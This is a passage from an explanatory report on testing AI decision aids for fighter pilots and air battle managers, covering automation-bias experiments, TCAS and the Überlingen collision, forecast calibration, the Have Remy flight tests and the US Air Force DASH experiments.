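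| Centaur | Test pilots in a Gripen E, once against a real Gripen D | "50/50", with no number of fights | Nilsson, Saab, Helsing | None reported |
| Saab's own agents | Flights in a Gripen E | An agent controlled the aircraft in long-range scenarios | Saab, through Airforce Technology | None reported |
| VIPR | Former pilots and a developer in a simulator | Favourable anecdotes | Johns Hopkins APL | One developer's recollection; he is not a pilot |
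| Starsage | F-16, F/A-18 and F-35 pilots in an exercise | Two exchanges, with no error rate or response time | Raft, through Defence Industry Europe | None reported |
| MATE | Three fighter pilots rating written answers | Average ratings of 4.00 to 4.40 out of 5 | Dantas | None; pilots rated its speed against searching the manual |

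## When do pilots follow the advice, and when do they follow it wrongly?

A pilot can err by following wrong advice or by rejecting good advice. Following wrong advice because one relies on the machine is a form of automation bias, which also includes missing a problem because the software did not flag it. Psychologists call the rejection of a program's good advice algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

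A pilot's average accuracy does not show whether they accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice. Suppose an aid labels 100 contacts as friendly or hostile and gets 90 right. A pilot who accepts every label is right about 90 contacts. So is a pilot who catches all ten wrong labels but also overrules ten correct ones.

| | Good advice followed | Good advice rejected | Bad advice followed | Bad advice rejected | Correct decisions |
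|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Second pilot | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

Both pilots are right 90% of the time, but if the ten wrong labels mark friendly aircraft as hostile, the first pilot may shoot at all ten. If the aid gets worse and labels only 70 contacts correctly, and the pilots keep their habits, the first pilot's accuracy falls to 70% while the second's rises to 92%.

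### Wrong prompts in simulated flights

Linda Skitka's *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a psychologist's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both forms of automation bias in 80 students. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated monitor that announced events and indicated which button to press. Skitka told this group that the gauges and map were always right but the monitor was sometimes wrong. Across 100 events, the monitor failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

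| Events | Average correct with the monitor | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the monitor was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which it was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it was wrong | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The monitor raised the total score by five points, so anyone judging by the total alone would have recommended it. But students with the monitor missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of them. Students with the monitor also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

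The monitor raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 51 when it failed. If those effects stayed the same, the monitor would lower average accuracy once it failed on more than about a fifth of events. This threshold is rough and treats all errors as equally serious. If one missed event matters as much as ten others, the monitor would do more harm than good at a much lower failure rate.

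The students underestimated the monitor, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Yet they often followed it when it was wrong, so people's estimates of a machine's reliability are a poor guide to how much they rely on it. Students who felt they could hand over responsibility for the gauges and map to the monitor made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify each instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside it. Students whose training explained automation bias followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after the normal training. This training did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

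Professional pilots make similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough evidence to do so.

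Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only after the experiment, and it may exist because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. A debriefing therefore cannot establish whether a pilot checked the advice, so a trial would need to record which displays the pilot looked at.

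Experience makes people less likely to follow wrong advice but does not prevent it, at least in medicine. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong more often than those of a product in use should be, but a pilot could face a similar sequence if an aid works well in training and fails in a new situation.

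The effort of checking advice also affects whether people follow it wrongly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. A fighter pilot who wants to check a recommended turn has to look away from something else, so checking is hardest when the pilot is busiest.

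### Command displays and status displays

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared status displays, which show the situation, with command displays, which show what to do. In a simulator, 27 pilots each flew 20 approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require nearly opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid.

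When the aid was accurate, both the status and command displays helped pilots handle the ice. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid. Their performance dropped most with the command display and when the icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Each group had only nine pilots, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have affected the size of the differences.

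A status display leaves the pilot to work out what to do, which takes time but also gives the pilot a chance to notice a contradiction. A command, such as an arrow pointing left, saves that time but removes that chance. The better display therefore depends on how often the aid is right. As an invented example, suppose pilots with accurate information succeed 95% of the time with commands and 90% with a status display, but with inaccurate information they succeed 40% and 70% of the time. Commands then give better results only if the information is right more than about 86% of the time.

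In a dogfight, a pilot may have no time to interpret a status display, so commands may work better even if the aid is less reliable. At long range, a pilot with a minute to spare can use a map of where enemy missiles can reach.

Researchers found a similar pattern when they pooled 18 other experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation generally went with better performance while it worked and worse performance after it failed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 when the automation worked and −0.34 after it failed. In six experiments that compared software that analyses information with software that also helps choose an action, the correlations were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90.

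The −0.90 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. A breakdown also differs from wrong advice, because a pilot whose display goes blank knows that the aid has failed, while a wrong arrow looks just like a right one. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

Jamieson and Skraaning consider the criteria for choosing the 18 experiments reasonable, but they doubt that such results can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. The experiments give designers a good reason to test command displays with wrong advice, but air combat is far more complex than most of the laboratory tasks, so the results can't show how large the effect would be in a fighter.

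### The West Point experiment

There is little research on automation bias in armed forces. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, on identifying aircraft. The cadets were future army officers, not pilots. The study compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public, aged 25 or under and from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

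Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. Participants read either that the adviser had been tested extensively or that the adviser was still being tested.

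Cadets changed 6.5% of their answers and the public 11.6%. (A separate summary in the paper gives higher rates, 14% and 23%, but a similar gap.) Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when it had not (4.6%), while the public's rate hardly differed. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group.

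Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust among cadets, possibly because of their training. A simpler explanation for part of the difference may be that the cadets were better at the task and so changed fewer answers. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to accept advice more often.

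The cadets' sensitivity to testing is reasonable in ordinary life, but it could not have improved their answers here because the suggestions were right or wrong at random. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the suggestion, whereas in most cockpits the pilot sees the aid's label first and may never form an independent opinion.

Kahn and colleagues counted errors in the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of these rounds. The AI was right in some of them, so participants who received wrong advice followed it more than 9% of the time. A test of a pilot's aid should report that rate separately, along with how often pilots reject correct advice.

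### How airliners tell pilots to climb or descend

The best-documented system that tells pilots which manoeuvre to fly is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners carry to avoid one another. It signals the transponders of nearby aircraft, uses the reply time to calculate each one's distance, and reads its height from the reply. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the aircraft meet. Two aircraft six nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots will meet in 24 seconds.

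TCAS first gives a traffic advisory, a status display that shows where the other aircraft is so that the pilots can look for it. If the danger remains, TCAS gives a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. This usually comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach.

TCAS predicts the results of climbing and descending and generally picks the one that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. Where possible, it avoids making them cross each other's altitude. It then chooses the gentlest command that gives enough separation. If both aircraft have TCAS, the systems exchange messages so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

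These predictions are based on a pilot who responds after five seconds and then accelerates gently up or down, at a quarter of a g, until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot in level flight who does this with 25 seconds left can climb about 460 feet, but one who takes ten seconds to respond climbs only about 335.

Pilots often respond less promptly than that. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop TCAS, analysed radar recordings of pilots around Boston who had received an advisory to climb. Only 13% responded as quickly and strongly as TCAS is designed for. Another 63% went the right way but later or more gently, and 24% went the opposite way. Some of these pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and decided that they did not need to climb, so their departures from the advice were not necessarily mistakes. Still, pilots do not always fly the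 advised manoeuvre as intended, even when the command is short, familiar and practised in simulators.

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, handles this uncertainty more directly. Its designers assign probabilities to the aircraft's possible movements and to pilots responding late or not at all. They also give each outcome a penalty, which is very high for a collision and small for an alert or a change of advice. A computer works backwards from the possible outcomes to find the advisory with the lowest expected penalty in each situation, and the aircraft carries the results in a table.

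Suppose a system assigns a penalty of 10,000 points to a collision and 10 to an alert. If the chance of a collision is 0.3% without an alert and 0.05% with one, the expected penalty is 30 points without an alert and 15 with one, so the system alerts. If the chances are 0.1% and 0.02%, the expected penalties are 10 and 12 points, so it does not alert. Raising the penalty for an alert reduces false alarms, which can teach pilots to ignore advice, but it also delays some warnings they need. People have to choose these penalties, as they do the weights for ranking manoeuvres.

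### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on a collision course at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller, who was working alone at two workstations in Zurich, noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction and kept descending after the controller, who did not know what TCAS had advised, repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided at about 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

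TCAS had chosen compatible manoeuvres, and the collision would almost certainly not have happened if both crews had followed them. But the Tupolev's crew had two conflicting instructions and had already begun to follow the one from the controller, since they were used to obeying controllers. German investigators found that the rules on which instruction took priority were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now state clearly that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller says otherwise. A later version of TCAS is also better at reversing its advice when one aircraft doesn't manoeuvre as expected.

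Fighter pilots can receive conflicting advice from several sources. A decision aid might recommend a left turn while a wingman calls for a right turn and a ground-collision warning signals the pilot to climb. If the pilot has four seconds to respond and spends three of them choosing between instructions, even the right choice may come too late. Air forces need to decide before the flight which source has priority, and anyone else giving instructions should be able to see what the aid has recommended.

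### An opponent who adapts

A rule of always following TCAS advice can work partly because both crews want to avoid a collision and their systems exchange recommendations. In combat, the opponent wants the pilot's manoeuvres to fail and will look for patterns in them. Han and colleagues' program, described earlier, learned to wait for its opponent's compulsory climb away from the ground and then attack from behind.

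An aid's past record tells a pilot less about its future advice when an enemy can exploit its errors. Suppose the advice is wrong in only 5% of the situations that come up in training. If an enemy identifies those situations and can create them in half of all fights, the advice will be wrong half the time, even though the software has not changed. A pilot who saw 19 good recommendations out of 20 in training would still expect the next one to be good.

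An enemy can also make pilots distrust good advice. If false signals repeatedly trigger missile warnings, a pilot may start to ignore the aid, even when a warning is real. If the air force responded by telling pilots to follow every warning, the enemy could then use false signals to make them turn.

An aid can vary its advice at random to be harder to predict, but it may then look faulty to the pilot. It may also recommend a good manoeuvre that contradicts what pilots have learned. For example, the head-on gun attacks that helped to win the AlphaDogfight Trials went against accepted doctrine, according to the BBC. A pilot who rejected such a recommendation might be showing algorithm aversion, or might rightly doubt that a person could aim well enough.

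### Whether uncertainty displays and explanations help

To follow good advice and reject bad advice, a pilot needs something on the screen that differs between the two, which could be the software's uncertainty. Helldin, Ohlander and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Transparency of Automated Combat Classification* by having fighter pilots classify objects using three displays. The first showed text about the object, the second added a suggested class, and the third also added graphs of the sensor values and their uncertainty.

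The pilots classified the most objects correctly and reported the highest trust with the graphs. They also took longer than with the text alone, and their workload was slightly higher. The result supports showing uncertainty when pilots have time to study it, as they might beyond visual range, but not adding graphs to a missile warning.

A single confidence figure is quicker to read. In a later icing experiment, instructor pilots flew simulated approaches with an aid that was sometimes wrong. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw a continually updated estimate of its confidence. The second group stalled less often and was more likely to reverse a response that was not working. An overall figure of 80% is the same on every approach, so pilots cannot use it to work out which fifth of the advice to doubt. They can use the updated figure for this if it drops when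 the aid is wrong. It might stay high against a deceptive enemy, because a classifier can assign high confidence to a false signal.

Explaining the reasons for advice has less consistent effects. *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, separated the effects of recommendations from those of additional information about them in a simulated task of managing uncrewed vehicles. Recommendations made participants faster and more accurate. More information also made them faster, reduced their workload and raised their trust, but it improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. The researchers had expected information to help most when people had to decide without a recommendation.

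Participants without recommendations seemed to examine the information more closely, but they did not make better decisions. More information can therefore raise trust without improving decisions. If trust rises equally for good and bad advice, the pilot accepts more of both. When the aid is usually right, average results would improve, but the pilot would also be more likely to follow its wrong advice, as Skitka's students did.

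People who know the work well may judge an aid more by what it does than by its explanations. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked air traffic controllers to comment aloud while watching two programs direct simulated traffic. Both displays highlighted the other aircraft that had influenced each decision. Falcon, the more complex program, also displayed its plans, while Hawk, a rule-based program, planned only its next instruction.

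The highlights helped the controllers find mistakes. Hawk had treated one aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it, but the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster, which the controllers considered "basically nothing". At that rate, it would take 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles, the minimum separation. In another case, Hawk kept giving an aircraft headings when a competent controller would have let it return to its own route. The controllers grew more negative as such mistakes accumulated, even when Hawk's behaviour was safe and they could see the reasons for it.

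Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers need to see how a program decides before they will trust it, but also expect it to behave with professional competence. Their findings are preliminary, and the controllers watched the programs instead of working with them, so the study doesn't show whether the displays improved anyone's decisions. It does suggest that a fighter pilot would want to know which missile or aircraft made the aid recommend a turn, and would still lose confidence if the turn looked amateurish. Losing confidence would be justified if the turn was actually poor and not just unfamiliar.

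### The Cranfield dogfighting aid

The BAE Systems aid introduced at the start gives advice short enough for a dogfight and runs on an ordinary laptop. Emre Saldiran, one of its developers, is studying at Cranfield University in England. The BBC reports that the team took the aid's combat tactics from Wikipedia, which kept secret information out of the project.

The BBC's reporter lost three simulated fights to the program. Ben Westoby-Brooks, who flew Typhoons for the Royal Air Force and works for BAE Systems, beat it. Although the program was his opponent rather than his adviser, his win affects how a pilot should read its warning of a 70% chance of losing a fight. A probability learned from fights flown by the program describes how the program would do from that position, so a better pilot may have good reason to fight anyway, and a worse one would need a stronger warning. To make the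 figure useful to a particular pilot, the developers would have to measure how often pilots of similar ability lose from such positions. Their account of the aid includes no comparison of pilots flying with and without it.

Saldiran and colleagues later tried to explain the tactics such programs learn. Their 2024 paper, *Towards Global Explainability of Artificial Intelligence Agent Tactics in Close Air Combat*, uses reward decomposition, which splits an action's total expected reward into parts. For example, a hard turn might have an expected reward of 0.4, made up of 0.6 for position and −0.2 for energy, while a gentle turn has 0.3, made up of 0.2 for position and 0.1 for energy. A pilot can then see that the program ranks the hard turn higher because it gains 0.4 more for position and loses only 0.3 for energy compared with the gentle turn.

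Saldiran and colleagues use the method to map which goals a program gives most weight to in different tactical situations and to find its weaknesses. This mainly helps engineers who want to correct the program. It could also help pilots in a briefing or debriefing, when they have time to ask why the program chose a manoeuvre that loses energy. During a dogfight, the pilot could probably read no more than one word, such as "position". Even an accurate explanation shows only how the program reached its choice. If the program has learned to give position too much weight, an accurate explanation will contain that bad reason, and the pilot has to recognise that it is bad.

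### The Stanford and US Air Force trial

A trial by Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School compares the same pilots with and without an assistant, in emergencies rather than combat. The assistant, which runs on an iPad, searches checklists and manuals for passages that match a pilot's problem and returns guidance within seconds. Mykel Kochenderfer, who leads the Stanford laboratory that developed it, previously worked on the methods behind ACAS X.

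According to Cassidy Beach's *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, 24 pilots from the school flew a Learjet 25 business jet through two scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it. The team wanted to measure how the assistant affected pilots' workload, decisions and ability to diagnose hard-to-interpret faults. The team tested more dangerous failures, including several in succession, in a simulator at Stanford.

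The researchers were still analysing the results in January 2026 and planned to publish them in a paper. FlightGlobal also reported that the results were pending. The comparison is useful, but the available accounts don't yet show whether the assistant helps. Stanford has since built a new version that can speak and process images, so the results may apply only to an older version.

Comparing each pilot's results with and without the assistant removes much of the variation between pilots, but a trial of 24 people would probably still detect only a fairly large effect, of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Besides varying the order, the team would need to use each scenario equally often with and without the assistant, because an easier scenario would favour the condition in which pilots flew it. Neither account reports whether the team did this.

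Neither account mentions tests in which the researchers made the assistant give wrong guidance. They worked to reduce invented answers, but a lower error rate can make the remaining errors harder to catch, because pilots get used to good advice. Captain Jorge Cervantes, a member of the test team, said the flights helped him understand which information pilots trusted and what follow-up questions they asked. To find out whether pilots trusted the right information, the team could include a few wrong answers in a simulator and count how many the pilots followed and how many correct answers they rejected.

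## How can anyone know whether the advice is reliable?

A tactical decision aid can be reliable in four ways. Its tracks and labels can match the aircraft that are actually there. It can correctly predict where aircraft and missiles will go. The option it recommends can be better than the alternatives. And pilots can perform better with it than without it. Success in one is weak evidence of success in the others. An aid could track an opponent perfectly, predict a missile's reach to within a kilometre, and still advise a retreat that gives up a patrol point without gaining anything. It could also recommend excellent turns but display them in a way that pilots read too late to fly them.

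| Question | A test that answers it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the picture right? | Fly against aircraft that record their own positions, then compare the recordings with the tracks | Aircraft and signals that were not in the test |
| Is the prediction right? | Compare each forecast with what happened next | Whether the forecast leads to a good choice |
| Is the recommended option good? | Play out the recommendation and its rivals many times from the same position, or ask experts to judge them | Whether a pilot could fly it in time |
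| Does the pilot do better with the aid? | Have the same pilots fight with and without it, including when it is wrong | Which part of the aid made the difference |

Testing a recommended manoeuvre can take thousands of simulated fights. Suppose researchers run 1,000 fights with the recommended turn and 1,000 with another turn, all from the same position and against the same kind of opponent. The aircraft survives 82% of the time with the recommended turn and 85% with the other. The standard error of that 3-point gap is about 1.7 points, so chance could explain it. With 4,000 fights for each turn, the same gap would be good evidence that the software had recommended the worse turn, but only for that position and that kind of opponent.

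### Why combat settles so little

War provides little data for checking a decision aid. If the aid warned pilots of probable defeat in four engagements and they lost three, the true rate of loss after such warnings could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. At long range, a pilot who fires and turns away may not even learn whether the missile hit.

Much of the remaining evidence is secret. Developers rarely know exactly how an enemy missile performs, and their own air force restricts data about its weapons. The US Air Force ran its recent planning experiments on unclassified approximations of real performance data because approval to use new software on classified networks might have taken months, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

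Opponents adapt, so advice that worked in past fights may not keep working. Even a perfectly recorded fight shows the result of only one choice. If a pilot turns left as advised and survives, nobody finds out what a right turn would have done.

Short-term predictions are much easier to check. After every training flight, engineers can check whether the opponent was where the software had predicted five seconds earlier, without anyone firing a missile. They can also run the software during normal flights without showing pilots its output, then compare its tracks and forecasts with the recordings. This is inexpensive and carries no risk that a pilot will follow bad advice. However, it can't show how good the recommended manoeuvres were, because the pilots weren't following them.

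### What a 70% chance of losing means

The Cranfield dogfighting aid can warn a pilot of a 70% chance of losing, for example. A single fight can't show whether that figure was right, because a pilot who wins may have been one of the other 30%. The figure is calibrated if pilots lose about 70% of the fights over many such warnings. In 100 of those fights, a calibrated program would usually be followed by between 61 and 79 losses, so 75 losses would be no cause for concern, but 90 would be.

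To check a whole program, engineers group its forecasts by the stated probability and count the losses in each group. The figures below are invented.

| Stated chance of losing | Fights | Losses if calibrated | Actual losses | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 44 | 11% |
| 40% | 300 | 120 | 138 | 46% |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 168 | 84% |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 97 | 97% |

This program underestimates the danger, most clearly at 70%, where the 28 extra losses are far more than chance would explain. The engineers could correct this by displaying 84% whenever the program calculates 70%.

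Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If pilots lose half of all fights, a program that always displays a 50% chance of losing is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help them distinguish one fight from another. The Brier score, a common measure that accounts for this, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, with a loss counted as 1 and anything else as 0, so lower scores are better. The program that always displays 50% scores 0.25. One that displays 10% for half the fights and 90% for the other half, and is also perfectly calibrated, scores 0.09.

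Simulation can supply the thousands of fights that this check needs, but only against simulated opponents. Suppose a program is calibrated against those opponents, and real ones are good enough to double the odds of a loss. When the program gives a 70% chance of losing, which is odds of 7 to 3, the real odds are 14 to 3, or about 82%. The correction from the table would not help, because it came from the same simulator.

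A proposal for army planning has the same limitation. The system described in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) would rank plans by their probability of success, expected damage and reliability, all estimated in an AI-based wargame. However, it would also indicate the phases in which each plan gains or loses its advantage, which would give testers several smaller predictions to check in an exercise instead of a single final result.

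Records of real use can mislead as well, because pilots act on the warnings. Suppose an aid warns of a 70% chance of losing in 100 fights. Pilots leave 80 of them, see some reason to stay in the other 20, and lose eight of those. The recorded loss rate is 40%, so the warnings seem too high. But if the pilots who left would have lost 62 of their 80 fights by staying, the total would have been 70 losses in 100, as the aid predicted. Researchers can avoid this problem in a simulator by hiding the warning and letting every fight run to its end.

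### From simulation to a real aircraft

Flight tests can show whether behaviour learned in simulation carries over to a real aircraft. The two best-documented recent examples used the X-62A VISTA, the US Air Force's experimental F-16, and in both the software flew the aircraft rather than advising a pilot.

Throughout 2025, students at the US Air Force's Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works on Have Remy, an Air Force project on evading missiles. According to the magazine Aerospace America, the project trained its programs in simplified simulations that varied at random, rather than in one very accurate simulator. To take an invented example, an aircraft might roll 10% too slowly in one run and 10% too quickly in the next. A program that learns to cope with the whole range cannot depend on one exact roll rate, and the real aircraft's rate should fall inside that range.

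Lockheed Martin developed dozens of programs, and the best advanced to more realistic simulations. In the last of these, students sat in a cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to see in flight. At least five programs then controlled the X-62A on about six flights in autumn 2025. The crew took off, chose a program and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. Each run ended when the program dodged a simulated missile, failed to dodge it or exceeded a safety limit.

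The aircraft mostly did what the team expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. But at times Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, didn't recognise the manoeuvre as a traditional way of evading a missile. To go left, a program once banked right and pushed the nose down instead of banking left and pulling. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer, recalled floating out of his seat in the negative g.

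That manoeuvre may be a good one that pilots avoid because it is unpleasant, or it may equally exploit a flaw in the simulated missile. Engineers could investigate by flying it against a missile model built by someone else and comparing the miss distance with that of an ordinary hard turn. Until they did, a pilot advised to fly it would have reason to hesitate. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes an earlier DARPA test in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him.

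The participants told Aerospace America that they wanted to know whether the training method carried over from simulation to flight, and all agreed that it did. They were not testing whether the programs could dodge every missile, which was impossible in some scenarios. The participants had all worked on the project, and the article gives no measurement of how closely the flights matched the simulations. The missile was also still simulated during the flights over California. Flying a real aircraft can reveal errors in the simulated aircraft, but if the simulated missile turns too slowly, the flights won't reveal it, because the program will dodge that missile as successfully in the air as it did on the ground.

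The X-62A intercepts mentioned earlier used a real infrared sensor and a real target. Lockheed Martin also said, in a statement reprinted by I-Connect007, that integration and ground testing took three months. It did not say how many attempts produced the 27 intercepts in eight flights, or how the target manoeuvred. Even if there were only 27 attempts and all succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 10%.

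For an advisory aid, the intercepts are useful evidence that software can act on a live infrared track, with its noise and gaps. Have Remy gives some reason to think that a program trained on varied simulations can choose manoeuvres that a real aircraft can fly. Neither tests how well a pilot could fly those manoeuvres if the software only recommended them.

Instructors may become another source of evidence. Trimble reports in *Debrief* that AI agents at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida are learning to fly the F-16 on a syllabus much like that of human students, beginning with tactical intercepts. This gives instructors a familiar standard, but they learned which exercises predict later performance from experience with people. A program that passes the same exercises may still fail at something no human student would find difficult.

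### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published success rates for machine recommendations from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments with air battle managers. Each sprint lasts about two weeks and concerns one of the 52 decisions in a model of command and control. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the model, told DefenseScoop that "we're not professional scientists" but that his team was trying to use the scientific method (*Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, 2025).

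In the first DASH sprint, in April 2025, software recommended what to do about an object of interest, such as attack, rescue or resupply. The official release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), describes the kind of comparison that most trials with pilots lack. Battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. With the software, decisions took about a seventh of the time, and it produced three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on par with human error". If that means an equal error rate, the software also produced three times as many wrong solutions. The battle managers always used the new tools second, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

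The second sprint, in July 2025, dealt with choosing a weapon for a target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was again as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the experiments, said that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. He added that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave The War Zone the example of the software proposing an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said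 in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

The number of options makes such errors harder to catch. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of those 300 were valid, 90 would be bad, and a person who spent 30 seconds on each option would need two and a half hours to check them all. In practice, people will look at the top few. Because the tools ranked their options, the share of top-ranked options that were valid would be more informative, but none of these accounts includes it.

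The most striking rates come from the third sprint, in September 2025, when seven teams built software to generate complete courses of action. These are plans that include supporting aircraft, fuel, timing and routes. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the official release, gives these results:

| | Time | Options judged viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| People without the tools | About 19 minutes | 48% |
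| Best software tool | Under a minute | 97% |

The release does not name the judges, define "viable" or give the number of options they assessed. Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the judges knew which plans came from software, or how often two judges would have agreed. High agreement would not by itself show that the judgements were reliable, because two judges who each call 90% of plans viable would agree on 82% of them even if they decided at random.

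The 97% is also the best tool's score, while the 48% is the figure for people in general. The highest of several scores is likely to be partly due to luck. If seven tools each produced valid plans 85% of the time and the judges assessed 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 93%. Luck like this could explain a few points of the difference between 97% and 48%, but nowhere near all of it.

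Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the experiments, gave Breaking Defense several other reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems involving ships, satellites and cyber operations, put them under stress and allowed them an hour. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, but the company with the 97% tool had reformatted all of it for its software beforehand. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

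Weather is also a concern, because Claude's example of a bad option from the second sprint involved cloud. Henley said the simulation in the third sprint could not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand. The release does not mention cloud that would blind an infrared-guided weapon, so the 97% does not show that the developers had fixed that type of error.

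The published rates also compare software alone with people alone, so they help show whether the recommended options are good, but not whether a battle manager does better with the tool. In its solicitation for the experiment, copied by BidNet Direct, the government asked how many decisions the human-machine team misses, how accurate the team is and how confident the operator feels in its solution. The release reports none of these measurements, although one participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a starting point.

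Later experiments have not yet produced comparable rates. In May 2026, the Air Force combined tools for all three tasks in an experiment called MASH. Henley explains in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the people who used the tools also evaluated them, with the developers sitting behind them. That is a good way to improve software quickly, but evaluators who helped shape a tool are not independent. One captain said that his team went from one task an hour to five or six. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

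Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes another sprint, in which software from the Air Force Research Laboratory assessed runs with and without the tools as they happened. This should make the scoring more consistent. But the release calls the results "process execution metrics", which suggests they measure how the work proceeded rather than whether the plan would have succeeded. It also promises more problems with no perfect answer. A judge can't simply mark a plan for such a problem valid or invalid, so the better test may be to play it out against an opponent trying to defeat it.

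Battle managers sit at desks and have minutes to think, so the fact that one of these tools was right 97% of the time does not show that a pilot's aid would be. The experimental design is easier to transfer. Air forces could use it to compare pilots with and without an aid, provided that they varied which came first and used judges who did not know where each plan came from.

### A simple monitor for a complex program

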